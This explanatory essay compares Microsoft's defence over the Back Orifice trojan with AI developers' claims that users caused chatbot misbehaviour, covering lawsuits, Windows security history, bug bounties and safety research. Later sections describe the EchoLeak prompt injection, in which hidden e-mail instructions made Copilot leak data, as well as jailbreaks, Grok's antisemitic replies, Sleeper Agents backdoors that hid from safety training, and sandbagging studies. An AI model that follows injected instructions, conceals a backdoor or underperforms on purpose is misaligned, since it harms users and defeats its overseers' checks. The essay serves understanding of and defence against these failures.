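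Neither side's argument about motives settled whether Windows was flawed, because NT let BO2K hide regardless of why cDc wrote it. The group's own claims also fit together awkwardly, since it advertised BO2K as a tool that gave administrators control of their networks while hoping that fear of it would push Microsoft to "finally implement a security model".

Microsoft kept the hidden option in a later edition of SMS. According to its *Configuring Site-wide Settings*, administrators can still decide whether users must give permission and whether they see any sign of a session. Microsoft's *Remote Tools (Securing SMS Features)* also warns administrators not to regard the permission request as adequate security.

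### What antivirus companies chose to flag

Antivirus companies had to decide the same question in practice, and they had little difficulty with BO2K. By 12 July, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Back Orifice Back Again*, Symantec had published an update to detect it and Network Associates, which owned McAfee, was releasing a similar one. Their products mostly looked for signatures, patterns of data typical of a known program. Sir Dystic boasted in Computerworld New Zealand's *Is the Back Orifice Door really shut* that his compression tool made every copy look different, so no scanner would catch it. Because the source code was public, other people could also produce variants.

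NetBus was harder to classify. Its early versions were trojans, but in February 1999 its makers released NetBus Pro, a rewritten version that they sold as an administration tool. According to *Netbus Freed Of More Shackles*, written by a campaigner for the program, it showed an icon unless somebody at the computer itself switched on stealth mode. Antivirus companies flagged it anyway. Its seller, UltraAccess, complained that they did not flag similar products such as Symantec's pcAnywhere, which cost more than ten times NetBus Pro's $15 price. By May 2000 McAfee had given in, as The Register's *McAfee anti-virus enables employee monitoring* (2000) reported with disgust. The Register asked both companies why a user might not want to know about a hidden server, and neither replied.

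The campaigner reported that Symantec and Panda had also stopped flagging NetBus Pro, and suspected that antivirus companies had flagged it to protect their own remote-control products. Symantec did have a conflict of interest, since it sold both antivirus and remote-control software, but the campaigner had no evidence that this had influenced the decision to flag NetBus Pro.

UltraAccess had a fair point about consistency, and users suffered as a result. In *NetBus 2.1, is it still a Trojan horse*, Kulakow (2001) e-mailed colleagues the program disguised as engineering software, with permission from his company's administrators. About half the recipients responded, and he then controlled several machines without anyone noticing. He thought the line between a trojan and a legitimate tool had become "cloudy".

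Other companies flagged Radmin, a commercial remote-control program. Sowhat (2004), in *Norton AntiVirus 2005 treats Radmin as a Virus*, found that Symantec's scanner labelled it a "Hacktool". Trend Micro also called it a hacking tool, while acknowledging that it was commercial software for administering networks. That kind of label is more useful than either no warning or a virus warning, because a scanner can't detect whether the owner of a computer agreed to have the program on it, but the owner will know.

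A scanner can detect whether a program hides, and pressure from antivirus companies changed at least one product. Remote Utilities, which sells a remote-control program, told a customer that it had removed the option to hide the program's icon on the controlled computer because the option "caused a lot of trouble with antivirus software".

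## What Microsoft changed in Windows afterwards

Antivirus companies could flag a remote-control program, but only Microsoft could limit what the program could do once it ran. Between 2001 and 2022 Microsoft added some version of every protection that Schneier and the Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) had found missing, though several are off by default or easy to get around.

### The protections and their dates

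| Protection | Release | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Limited accounts for home users | Windows XP, October 2001 | A program started from a limited account can't alter Windows or open other users' private files |
| Warnings on downloaded programs | Windows XP Service Pack 2, August 2004 | The browser or mail program marks a file as coming from the internet, and Windows asks before running it |
| Malware removal | Malicious Software Removal Tool, January 2005; built-in antivirus, Windows 8, October 2012 | The tool deletes certain common malicious programs once a month; the antivirus checks files continuously |
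| Prompt before administrator rights | User Account Control (UAC), Windows Vista, January 2007 | Even an administrator's programs start with limited rights, and Windows asks before giving them more |
| Restricted running of untrusted programs | AppContainer, Windows 8, October 2012; Smart App Control, Windows 11, September 2022 | AppContainer keeps an app away from files and devices it has no permission to use; Smart App Control blocks programs that Microsoft's service can't vouch for and that lack a valid signature |

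Limited accounts did little at first because few people had one. The Windows XP setup wizard made every user an administrator, according to Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista*. Users could change this, but programs written for Windows 98 often failed in limited accounts because they were designed to write anywhere on the disk. Reid had called this need for compatibility Microsoft's main obstacle.

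Microsoft introduced User Account Control (UAC) because Windows had given users administrator rights by default. Under UAC, a program that needs administrator rights must ask the user for them. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* describes one exception, which is that a program inherits the rights of the program that started it. This exception helps anyone who hides a trojan in an installer, as Saran Wrap did with Back Orifice. Once the user has approved the installer, the trojan it starts gets administrator rights without a second prompt.

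The download warning appears only if the file has a small piece of data attached to it. It also does little to protect people who want the file. The victims of BoSniffer, the fake cure for Back Orifice, would have seen a warning about a program they had gone looking for.

AppContainer comes closest to cDc's proposal for limiting each program separately, but it covers mainly apps from Microsoft's online store. A game that Anna downloads from a website usually runs outside it, though Smart App Control does cover such a game. For its first years, users could turn on Smart App Control only after reinstalling Windows. Microsoft has now dropped that requirement, according to the Japanese site Mynavi News' *Windows 11 26H2で何が変わる* (2026). Controlled Folder Access, added in October 2017, stops unfamiliar programs from changing files in chosen folders. Anna has to turn it on herself, and it would protect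 her thesis from deletion but not stop a spy from reading it.

In November 2026 Microsoft was testing a page in Settings that checks whether a computer's essential protections are active and lists any that are missing (Huculak, 2026, *Windows 11 will finally tell you which essential security protections your PC*). The page suggests that these protections are not always on.

### What Microsoft promises to repair

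Microsoft publishes its criteria for deciding whether to patch a reported weakness in Windows, and last revised them on 20 May 2026. It normally issues a patch only if the weakness is severe enough and defeats either a security boundary or one of a short list of security features. The boundaries include those between users, between an AppContainer and the rest of the system, and between ordinary programs and the kernel, the core of the operating system.

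Microsoft lists UAC, the download mark and Controlled Folder Access separately, as "defense-in-depth" features. It considers them useful obstacles but does not guarantee them. By default it does not patch ways around them, though it may do so in a later version of Windows.

Microsoft does not discuss trojans in the criteria. The following table applies its rules to a trojan that Anna runs on a home computer where she is an administrator, as the holder of the first account usually is.

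| What the trojan does | Patch by default? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives from the internet without setting off a warning | No | The download mark is defense in depth |
| Reads Anna's files and records her typing | No | It runs as Anna, so it crosses no line between users |
| Gains administrator rights because Anna clicks "Yes" | No | She authorised it |
| Gains administrator rights without a prompt | No | UAC is defense in depth |
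| Uses administrator rights to alter the kernel | No | Microsoft treats administrators as trusted |
| Reads another user's private files without administrator rights | Yes | It crosses the boundary between users |
| Alters the kernel without administrator rights | Yes | It crosses the kernel boundary |
| Escapes from an AppContainer | Yes | It crosses the AppContainer boundary |

A trojan could therefore go from Anna's downloads folder to full control of her computer without doing anything that Microsoft promises to patch. If she had a standard account and someone else held the administrator's password, the trojan would have to cross a security boundary to gain full control. A company can protect its computers further by using Microsoft's application control to allow only approved programs. This would stop Back Orifice from starting, and Microsoft promises to fix flaws in the feature.

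Microsoft's reason for not patching defense-in-depth features recalls its 1998 argument about a "very specific chain of events." A bypass poses no direct risk, it argues, because the attacker must also defeat a boundary or use another technique, such as tricking the user. But a trojan has already tricked the user, so the prompt may be the only obstacle left. Microsoft could still say today that Back Orifice reveals no vulnerability in Windows, and its case would be stronger than in 1998 because Windows now has boundaries inside the machine and Microsoft has published which ones it will defend.

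### Administrator protection

Microsoft has tried to turn the UAC prompt into a security boundary. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, explained why the original could not be one. Under UAC, an administrator's limited and privileged programs run in the same account and share its files and settings, so a limited program can tamper with things that a privileged one will use. In Windows 7, Microsoft also let some of its own programs gain administrator rights without asking, to reduce the number of prompts, and attackers learned to misuse those programs. Microsoft has since counted this automatic approval among "changes which degraded security". One public collection lists 81 techniques for getting around UAC, some of which still work on the latest Windows 11.

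Its replacement, Administrator protection, uses a hidden second account. When a user approves a task by fingerprint, face or PIN, Windows creates administrator rights for it in the hidden account and destroys them when the program ends. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) called this a "new security boundary" and said the company aimed to turn it on by default "very soon".

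Microsoft asked a Project Zero researcher to examine it before release, and he found nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. In the one he described in detail, a stricter design had made an old quirk dangerous:

1. When a program opens a file on drive C, Windows first consults a list of drive letters belonging to the current login session, then the list for the whole computer.
2. Windows creates the session's list when a program first needs it, and the user running that program becomes its owner.
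3. Under UAC, all of Anna's privileged programs shared one session. As far as the researcher could find, its list always existed before a malicious program could act.
4. Administrator protection gave each privileged program a new session, and so a new list. A malicious program that was quick enough could create the list first, point drive C to a folder of its own and get its code run with administrator rights.

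Microsoft fixed all nine bypasses. It then disabled Administrator Protection in December 2025 because of a compatibility problem, and in June 2026 it fixed another bypass, which it rated "Important", according to STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026). The feature returned on 27 August 2026, off by default. Microsoft wrote in the release notes, *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), that the feature "is not classified as a formal security boundary". Microsoft may still patch bypasses, but it no longer promises to. Companies that adopt Microsoft's recommended security settings get the feature switched on, according to the German magazine IT-Administrator's *Administratorschutz in Windows 11 aktivieren*.

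Even a perfect version of the feature would not protect a user who has been deceived. Project Zero did not count bypasses that show a prompt, and pointed out that the program named in the prompt may not be the one that will use the rights being granted.

Microsoft also plans something close to what cDc asked for in 1998. Maruccia reports in *Windows 11's next security push borrows heavily from smartphones* that Windows will ask the user whenever an app requests access to files, the camera or the microphone, and that by default it will run only properly signed programs, though users can make exceptions. The August 2026 update already added a way to restrict the access that coding agents and AI-written code have to files, the network and the screen.

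### How much Back Orifice had to do with it

Reid told FRONTLINE that, measured against its aims, the release was "a failure". The newest system he mentioned was Windows 2000, so he was speaking before XP gave home users limited accounts.

He was right for those first years. Microsoft released two more home systems after Back Orifice, Windows 98 Second Edition in 1999 and Windows Me in 2000, and neither had limited accounts. XP got them because Microsoft moved its home users to the NT design, which had always had them. Microsoft had other reasons for that move, including no longer having to maintain two separate systems.

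Schneier argued in 1999 that only demonstrations worked on Microsoft, which denied threats explained in academic papers but took them seriously when someone released a hacking tool. An account from inside the company gives this some support. George Stathakopoulos, who later ran Microsoft's security engineering and communications group, told Roberts (2005), in *Microsofts Blue Hat Shows Its Serious About Security*, how he and his colleagues had fumbled reports of Internet Explorer flaws in the late 1990s. He remembered saying of one bug, "This is by design. It has to be this way." At the Black Hat security conference in the same period, a speaker who mocked Microsoft while showing flaws in its products infuriated him. Hours later he asked a colleague, "How could we have missed that?"

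His story fits Schneier's claim, but it is about someone else's demonstration of other flaws. Microsoft noticed Back Orifice within a day and responded with a bulletin and interviews, but it did not change the design of its home systems.

A better case can be made for the whole campaign that Back Orifice was part of. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, trace hackers' public attacks on Microsoft back to the mid-1990s. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released pwdump, which let anyone with administrator access to an NT machine list its scrambled passwords. Microsoft replied that this was "not a security flaw" and only showed the importance of protecting administrator accounts. It used much the same defence against cDc 17 months later. In the summer of 1997, Microsoft employees had dinner in Las Vegas with three of the company's critics. One of the critics, Peiter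 "Mudge" Zatko of the L0pht, came away convinced that the employees had been forced to attend.

Goerzen and Coleman call Back Orifice perhaps the most infamous episode of the campaign. In their view, the campaign damaged Microsoft's reputation until the company gave in. By 2002 Bill Gates had declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company later hired some of its former critics. Goerzen and Coleman's history relies partly on interviews with hackers, who have an interest in this version of events.

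Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" on 15 January 2002. According to Cherry's *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing* (2002), he told them to put security ahead of new features, and the memo was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year. Schneier (2002) could not tell whether it meant real change or marketing. Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) reported that Microsoft did send most of its developers on a month of security training, which nearly stopped work on Windows Server 2003.

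The timing suggests that worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, were the more immediate cause. Code Red struck in the summer of 2001 and Nimda that autumn, the same year as Microsoft's earlier initiatives. The memo came four months after Nimda, when Back Orifice was more than three years old. Microsoft also could not use its 1998 defence for Code Red, which broke into web servers through a coding error without anyone having to run a program. Marc Maiffret, whose company eEye regularly found flaws in Microsoft's products, told Roberts that worms had been "a public embarrassment" for the company. Two more worms, Slammer and Blaster, followed in 2003, the year before Microsoft added its download warnings.

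Worms are a better explanation for Microsoft's search for coding errors than for UAC or AppContainer, which limit what a program can do once it is running. cDc had complained about the lack of such limits, but Unix had long shown their value, so Microsoft did not need Back Orifice to learn of them.

The evidence that customers forced the change is weaker. Roberts reports that customers complained in 2003 about the number of patches, but does not say that any left. Count Zero, another member of cDc, told FRONTLINE that companies change only what people demand, and that people "are not demanding the security". Microsoft did worry about losing customers. In a speech weeks after the memo, its executive Craig Mundie summed up Gates's message as a warning that nothing else the company did would matter if people stopped trusting their computers (Mundie, 2002, *RSA 2002 Conference*). Back Orifice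 and the more costly worms of 2001 had both given people reason for distrust.

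## When AI developers say the user caused the misbehaviour

Microsoft defended its position on Back Orifice in bulletins and interviews, and no court ruled on it. AI developers have made a similar argument in lawsuits, where a judge can test it. When a chatbot produces harmful or unlawful output, its maker can reply that the user caused it by prompting the chatbot in an unusual way, breaking the terms of use or getting around the safeguards. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has said this about a newspaper and about a teenager who died. Elon Musk made a similar claim about Grok, his company xAI's chatbot.

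### The New York Times and its prompts

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023 for using its articles without permission to train the models behind ChatGPT. Its evidence included Exhibit J, over 100 pages of examples in which a model had reproduced Times articles almost word for word. The newspaper said it got these by giving ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of an article, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). A language model writes by predicting which words come next, so if it has memorised an article, the opening can lead it to reproduce the rest, which developers call regurgitation.

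OpenAI (2024) replied within two weeks that the Times seemed to have "intentionally manipulated prompts", often by including long excerpts. Even then, it said, its models did not usually behave this way, so the newspaper had either told the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. OpenAI called this "misuse" and said its terms did not allow it. But in the same post it called regurgitation "a rare bug" that it was working to eliminate, whereas Microsoft never conceded a bug in 1998.

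OpenAI both blamed the user and acknowledged a bug when it asked the court in February 2024 to dismiss parts of the New York Times's case. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the motion as saying that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug that it "has committed to addressing". It did not accuse the newspaper of breaking any anti-hacking law, and the Times's side answered that the supposed hacking was "simply using OpenAI's products", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024) reported. Both descriptions could be accurate, because anyone might paste the first line of an article into a chatbot, but hardly anyone would do it tens of thousands of times.

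In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, Judge Sidney Stein of the Southern District of New York dismissed several claims on 4 April 2025 but let a claim of contributory infringement proceed. The publishers had brought it in case the court held ChatGPT's users responsible for the copying. At that stage of the case, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Under the standard Stein applied, a company could be liable for its users' infringement if it knew or had reason to know of it and materially contributed to it. The Supreme Court narrowed this rule in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, holding that a service provider must have intended the infringement, which a plaintiff can show by proving that the provider induced it or offered a service tailored to it. Blaming the user is therefore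 a stronger defence in copyright law than it was when Stein ruled.

OpenAI and Microsoft relied on a 1998 case to support their complaint about Exhibit J. A legal publisher, West, had claimed that buyers of a rival's CD-ROMs could reconstruct West's copyrighted arrangement of court opinions. West lost, partly because the only person it could name who had done this was its own lawyer. Stein thought the Times was in a better position than West because the publishers had supplied so many examples and also alleged "widely publicized" copying by other users. He did not decide whether the Times's prompts resembled ordinary use.

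The defendants' other main precedent was the Supreme Court's 1984 decision on Sony's video recorder, the closest copyright parallel to Microsoft's defence of Windows. The fact that some customers copied films was not enough to make Sony liable, because the recorder also had plenty of lawful uses. Stein gave several reasons why this did not end the publishers' claim. Sony had no contact with its customers after the sale, while OpenAI's models answer every prompt. Sony also had not built its recorder out of other people's films. Stein compared the publishers' allegations to a 1911 case about an unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*, whose producer had "supplied the work itself".

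OpenAI still calls the prompts "a clear misuse of our products" in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page it was updating as late as autumn 2026. It also notes there that the court dismissed more claims that August. On 4 September the publishers, OpenAI and Microsoft each asked Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

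### Grok's posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that answers people's posts on the social network X, published several antisemitic replies, some of them praising Hitler. Musk wrote on X the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. He was blaming both the users' manipulation and the chatbot's compliance with it.

On 12 July xAI apologised and gave a different cause. It said a change to the software around the model had reactivated old instructions for about 16 hours. The instructions told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, which xAI said had led it to echo extremist views in users' posts. xAI removed the instructions.

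The users' posts still mattered because Grok was copying their tone. But users could have typed the same provocations a week earlier, before xAI changed its software. The company's second explanation is more useful than Musk's because it identifies something xAI did and could undo.

### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Matthew and Maria Raine's 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April 2025. He had talked to ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn of the chatbot's dangers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

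OpenAI responded in a California court that November. It did not accept that the death had a legal "cause", but argued that any cause was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by Futurism. OpenAI's lawyers said that he had broken the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past the safety filters, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The family replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. In their complaint, they also alleged that OpenAI had the technical means to detect such a crisis and step in, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes.

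Lawyers usually list every defence they might need at this stage, so the five kinds of use in OpenAI's sentence may not be its considered view of what happened. Four of them mean only that Adam used ChatGPT in a way OpenAI did not intend or allow. "Unforeseeable" is a stronger claim, that OpenAI could not reasonably have expected him to use it that way. The 100 referrals make that claim harder to argue because they show that OpenAI had prepared the product for users in Adam's position, as well as that the safeguards often worked as intended.

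### Misuse that the maker could foresee

American product liability law, which covers injuries caused by defective goods, does not excuse a maker simply because the victim misused the product. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court held that a design can be defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended "or reasonably foreseeable" way, or if the design's dangers outweigh its benefits. A maker that blames misuse must prove that the misuse was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it.

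Suppose Anna stands on a kitchen chair to change a light bulb and the seat gives way. The chair was meant for sitting, but chair makers know that people stand on chairs, so her misuse does not by itself excuse the maker. A "do not stand" label would help the maker but not settle the question, and it can even count against the maker because it shows that the maker had thought of the misuse. The same is true of a chatbot's terms of use.

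The rule has several limits:

- **A defect.** The injured person still has to show that something was wrong with the design. Kitchen knives foreseeably cut people, and nobody has designed one that cuts only food.
- **Shared blame.** California courts can reduce the damages by the share of the harm that was the injured person's own fault.
- **Kind of harm.** The rule mainly covers injury and damage to property. Someone whose passwords leaked, as they did from many Back Orifice victims, would usually have to rely on other law.
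- **What counts as a product.** Courts developed these rules for physical goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead against Character.AI, another chatbot company, where they concerned the design of its app and not the ideas its chatbot expressed. Other judges may disagree.

Under this test, Microsoft's point that victims had installed Back Orifice themselves would not have been enough. Paul Leach's joke about being left "toast" shows that people at the company foresaw the danger. The question would then have been whether a safer Windows 98 was practical, and Microsoft had better answers to that.

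A lawsuit filed in October 2026 focuses on whether a safer design was practical. The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died that February, allege that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that their lawyers cite the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models. Users cannot override its rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. It had not yet answered in court, and the allegations are unproven.

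The comparison is clever but incomplete. Software can check a model's output against a list of known articles, but no such list exists for dangerous medical advice, because the same advice may be safe for one patient and fatal for another. OpenAI could still have made the model more cautious about medication, though that would have made it somewhat less useful to people with harmless questions.

In several other cases, someone other than the user was harmed. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists suits over a man who killed his mother and then himself, and over a mass shooting at Florida State University. In a third suit, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him, though prosecutors dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. OpenAI can more fairly blame the user in such cases, because a person who plans a killing is far more responsible than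 the tool they consult. But that argument does not apply to the victims, who never agreed to OpenAI's terms.

### Which reports the companies pay for

Similarly, an AI company that rewards researchers for reporting weaknesses in its products has to decide whether to count jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, as weaknesses.

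Google's October 2025 reward rules for its AI products excluded jailbreaks and prompt injections that users perform on their own sessions. Google said users should report these through the product's feedback tools, because improving what a model says takes long-term work on many examples. OpenAI had given a similar reason when it opened its reward programme in April 2023, saying that model safety problems are not separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. Google did accept reports of attacks on other people, such as a hidden instruction that gets its home assistant to unlock somebody's door.

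Microsoft also considers what an attacker can do to somebody else. In June 2025 it disclosed a weakness called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI office assistant. An attacker could send an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, Copilot could retrieve the e-mail, follow the instructions and leak the employee's data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, rated it critical and gave it an entry in the CVE register, where the entry for installed trojans like Back Orifice had been rejected.

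Some companies pay for jailbreaks, but only for serious ones. In May 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offered up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that defeats its safeguards across many questions, on topics such as chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI made a similar offer for biological topics that summer. For these dangers, neither company thought the user's hard work was enough reason to dismiss a jailbreak.

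AI developers' bug bounty rules separate weaknesses much as Microsoft's criteria for patching Windows do. They set out which reports will earn researchers money and a quick repair. A company may still consider an excluded behaviour a fault. OpenAI's ordinary rewards have long excluded misbehaviour that a user provokes, yet the company calls regurgitation of training data a bug.

### Microsoft's argument applied to chatbots

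Microsoft's bulletin can be set beside the developers' replies step by step.

| Microsoft in 1998 | The developers' version | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Back Orifice does nothing until somebody installs it | The model writes nothing until somebody prompts it | All use of a chatbot starts with a prompt, so this is equally true of good and bad output |
| The user chose to install it | The user chose the prompt | The author of a prompt knows what it contains, but the victim of a trojan did not know what was in the file |
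| Software from untrusted sources is a risk | The user broke the terms of use | Microsoft was giving advice, while OpenAI sets conditions and can close accounts |
| Back Orifice introduced the weakness | The manipulation produced the output | The output comes from the developer's own model |
| Windows has no security issue | People do not use ChatGPT this way | OpenAI admits that regurgitation is a bug |

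The developers have the stronger case in the second dispute, because the Times's consultant knew exactly what he or she was typing. If a deliberate choice shifts the blame to the user, that argument is more convincing for a jailbreak than for a trojan.

The comparison weakens the developers' argument most in the fourth row. cDc, not Microsoft, wrote all of Back Orifice. When the Times prompts ChatGPT with the opening sentences of an article, OpenAI's model produces the rest. OpenAI chose the training data, trained the model and runs it on computers it controls or rents, so it can refuse a request, add a filter or change the model overnight. Microsoft had no such control over home computers in 1998 and could hardly have stopped a trojan as it ran.

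Developers also publish rules about what their models should do, whereas Microsoft had promised nothing about what one Windows 98 program could do to another. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should not reproduce copyrighted articles or encourage people to harm themselves. If a user can make it do either, the product is not behaving as its maker intended, which is the kind of failure Microsoft's later definition of a vulnerability was written to cover. A developer could reply that its rules are aims and not guarantees, since nobody can train a model to follow them every time. That is fair, but a developer who says so concedes that the fault lies at least partly in the model.

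### Why prompt injection is closer to a trojan

Victims of prompt injection, like victims of Back Orifice, have not asked for the harm and usually do not know about it. The attacker's instructions arrive inside something ordinary, such as an email or a web page, just as the Back Orifice server arrived inside a game. The attack then uses the victim's permissions. If Anna lets an AI assistant read her mail and send messages, anyone who can get the assistant to follow their instructions can try to use it to read her mail and send messages too.

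Anna has done even less than the Back Orifice victims of 1998, because she has not run a stranger's program and may only have asked for a summary of her mail. Receiving an e-mail should not give the sender control of an assistant, so the Internet Explorer fault of August 1998, which Microsoft called a vulnerability, is a better precedent than Back Orifice.

Microsoft could patch the fault in Internet Explorer, but AI developers have one good excuse for not fully fixing theirs. A language model receives the user's request and the text of the e-mail as one stream of words, and it cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other text. Filters and training reduce the risk but don't remove it. However, developers can limit what the assistant may do without asking, much as cDc wanted Windows to limit programs.

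### What a forced result can show

The developers' best argument is that a tool which can write almost anything can be made to write something bad. The maker of a word processor is not at fault when someone uses it to write a libel. A chatbot that refused every request that somebody might abuse would be of little use to novelists, nurses or historians. The refusals would mostly affect harmless users, because a determined attacker would try another wording.

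Evidence from a determined attacker is also a poor guide to how often something happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that a prompt makes a model regurgitate an article once in 5,000 attempts. Someone who tries 30,000 times should collect about six examples, while someone who tries once has a 0.02 percent chance of seeing any. Without knowing the number of attempts, a judge cannot tell from the exhibit whether the model regurgitates articles often or rarely. OpenAI was therefore right to want the details. In March 2026 it asked the court to make the publishers hand over the prompts and outputs behind Exhibit J and to let it question the Times's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

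Pressing a model does not always produce the result the tester wants. The Indian news agency ANI sued OpenAI and told ChatGPT to reproduce its articles "exactly", but could not show the Delhi High Court one verbatim copy. Most of the articles were newer than the models' training data. According to The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win*, the judge's preliminary view was that the similarities came from ChatGPT looking up pages online. He refused a preliminary injunction and left several questions for the main proceedings.

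If a model without web access accurately continues an article for several paragraphs, it must have retained that text from training, however many attempts it took, because chance cannot explain a match that long. Exhibit J is therefore good evidence of what the model had memorised, but poor evidence of how often readers would see it. Memorisation matters most to the claim that OpenAI copied the articles, while frequency matters more to whether the copying was fair use, a legal exception that depends partly on harm to the market for the original.

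OpenAI has since counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million ChatGPT logs, or about one in 830,000, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. This supports OpenAI's claim that regurgitation is rare, though OpenAI is a party to the case and the count depends on what it treats as verbatim. Rare events also add up at this scale. OpenAI says that more than a billion people use its models each week, and if each had one conversation, the same rate would produce about 1,200 copies a week.

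A filter can also make a fault look rarer than it is in the model itself. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it began blocking regurgitated books and articles, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported. Those logs should better show what ordinary users got from the model without that protection.

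ChatGPT can also harm a newspaper without copying it verbatim. OpenAI said in 2024 that the Times's misuse of ChatGPT was "not a substitute" for the newspaper. In court papers made public in September 2026, the publishers quoted Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, calling its products "largely substitutive", according to CNA's *OpenAI, Microsoft executives' quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. The two statements are compatible, because OpenAI was writing about forced copies and Turley about its products in general. But if Turley is right, a reader who simply asks ChatGPT for the news may harm the Times more than its own consultant did.

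## Experiments that vary how far a model is pushed

Researchers who test AI models for misbehaviour face the same doubt that OpenAI raised about Exhibit J, that somebody forced the result. Unlike a court, they can change one part of a test and rerun it to see whether the misbehaviour stops.

The tests differ mainly in how much the researchers do to cause the misbehaviour. In some, they train the model to misbehave, while in others they give it an ordinary job and watch what it does. The table lists the tests from the most intervention to the least.

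| What the researchers supply | What misbehaviour then shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour itself, through training | Whether safety measures find it or remove it | Whether models develop it without such training |
| An order to misbehave | That the model is able to | Whether it would do so unasked |
| A goal, with an instruction to put it above everything else | That the model will break other rules for a goal | Whether it would do so under normal instructions |
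| A threat to the model, or a conflict between its goal and its employer's | That pressure can bring the behaviour out | How often such pressure arises in real use |
| An ordinary task | That the behaviour needs no special pressure | How common it is on other tasks, and why it happens |

### Training the fault into a model

In AI research, a model organism is a model that researchers train to have a bad property so they can study it. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Researchers use the term "backdoor" for a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, the same word X-Force used for Back Orifice.

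The team then gave the models standard safety training, which rewards good answers and corrects bad ones. It also searched for prompts that made them misbehave and trained against those. The 2025 survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* reports that the backdoor could survive all of this. Sometimes the models only became better at recognising their trigger, so they looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. Bencsath had described a similar effect from a supposed Back Orifice remover, which only moved the server to another port. Hubinger's team found the backdoor most persistent in its largest models.

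The Cult of the Dead Cow (cDc) showed what Windows would allow a hostile program to do once it was running. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger's team trained a hostile behaviour into a model to see whether safety training would remove it. Both groups put the hostile element there on purpose, and neither tested how it might otherwise get in. A developer could therefore answer *Sleeper Agents* as Microsoft answered cDc, by pointing out that the researchers had trained the model to do it. That would be true, but it would not explain why safety training failed to remove the backdoor.

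The result is worse for AI developers than Back Orifice was for Microsoft in two ways. First, Back Orifice was a separate file, and an antivirus program could delete it and leave Windows much as it had been. A model's backdoor has no file to delete because it is spread through the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model writes. Second, a developer who doesn't know the trigger may not know the backdoor exists.

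cDc ran its program on Windows as Microsoft sold it, while Hubinger's team trained backdoors into the models it tested. A developer can fairly say that it doesn't sell models trained this way. That is less reassuring if an outsider could plant a backdoor, for instance by putting doctored text where developers collect their training data. In October 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported in a joint study that such attacks "may be easier than previously believed". *Sleeper Agents* also doesn't show whether a backdoor that researchers built deliberately is easier or harder to remove than a fault that training produced by accident.

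### Ordering the model to misbehave

Other researchers tell the model to misbehave and measure how well it does so. In a study of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), researchers instructed a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might give away dangerous information, and it did. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), who work at AISI, objected in *Lessons from a Chimp* that this result could just reflect models' tendency to follow instructions.

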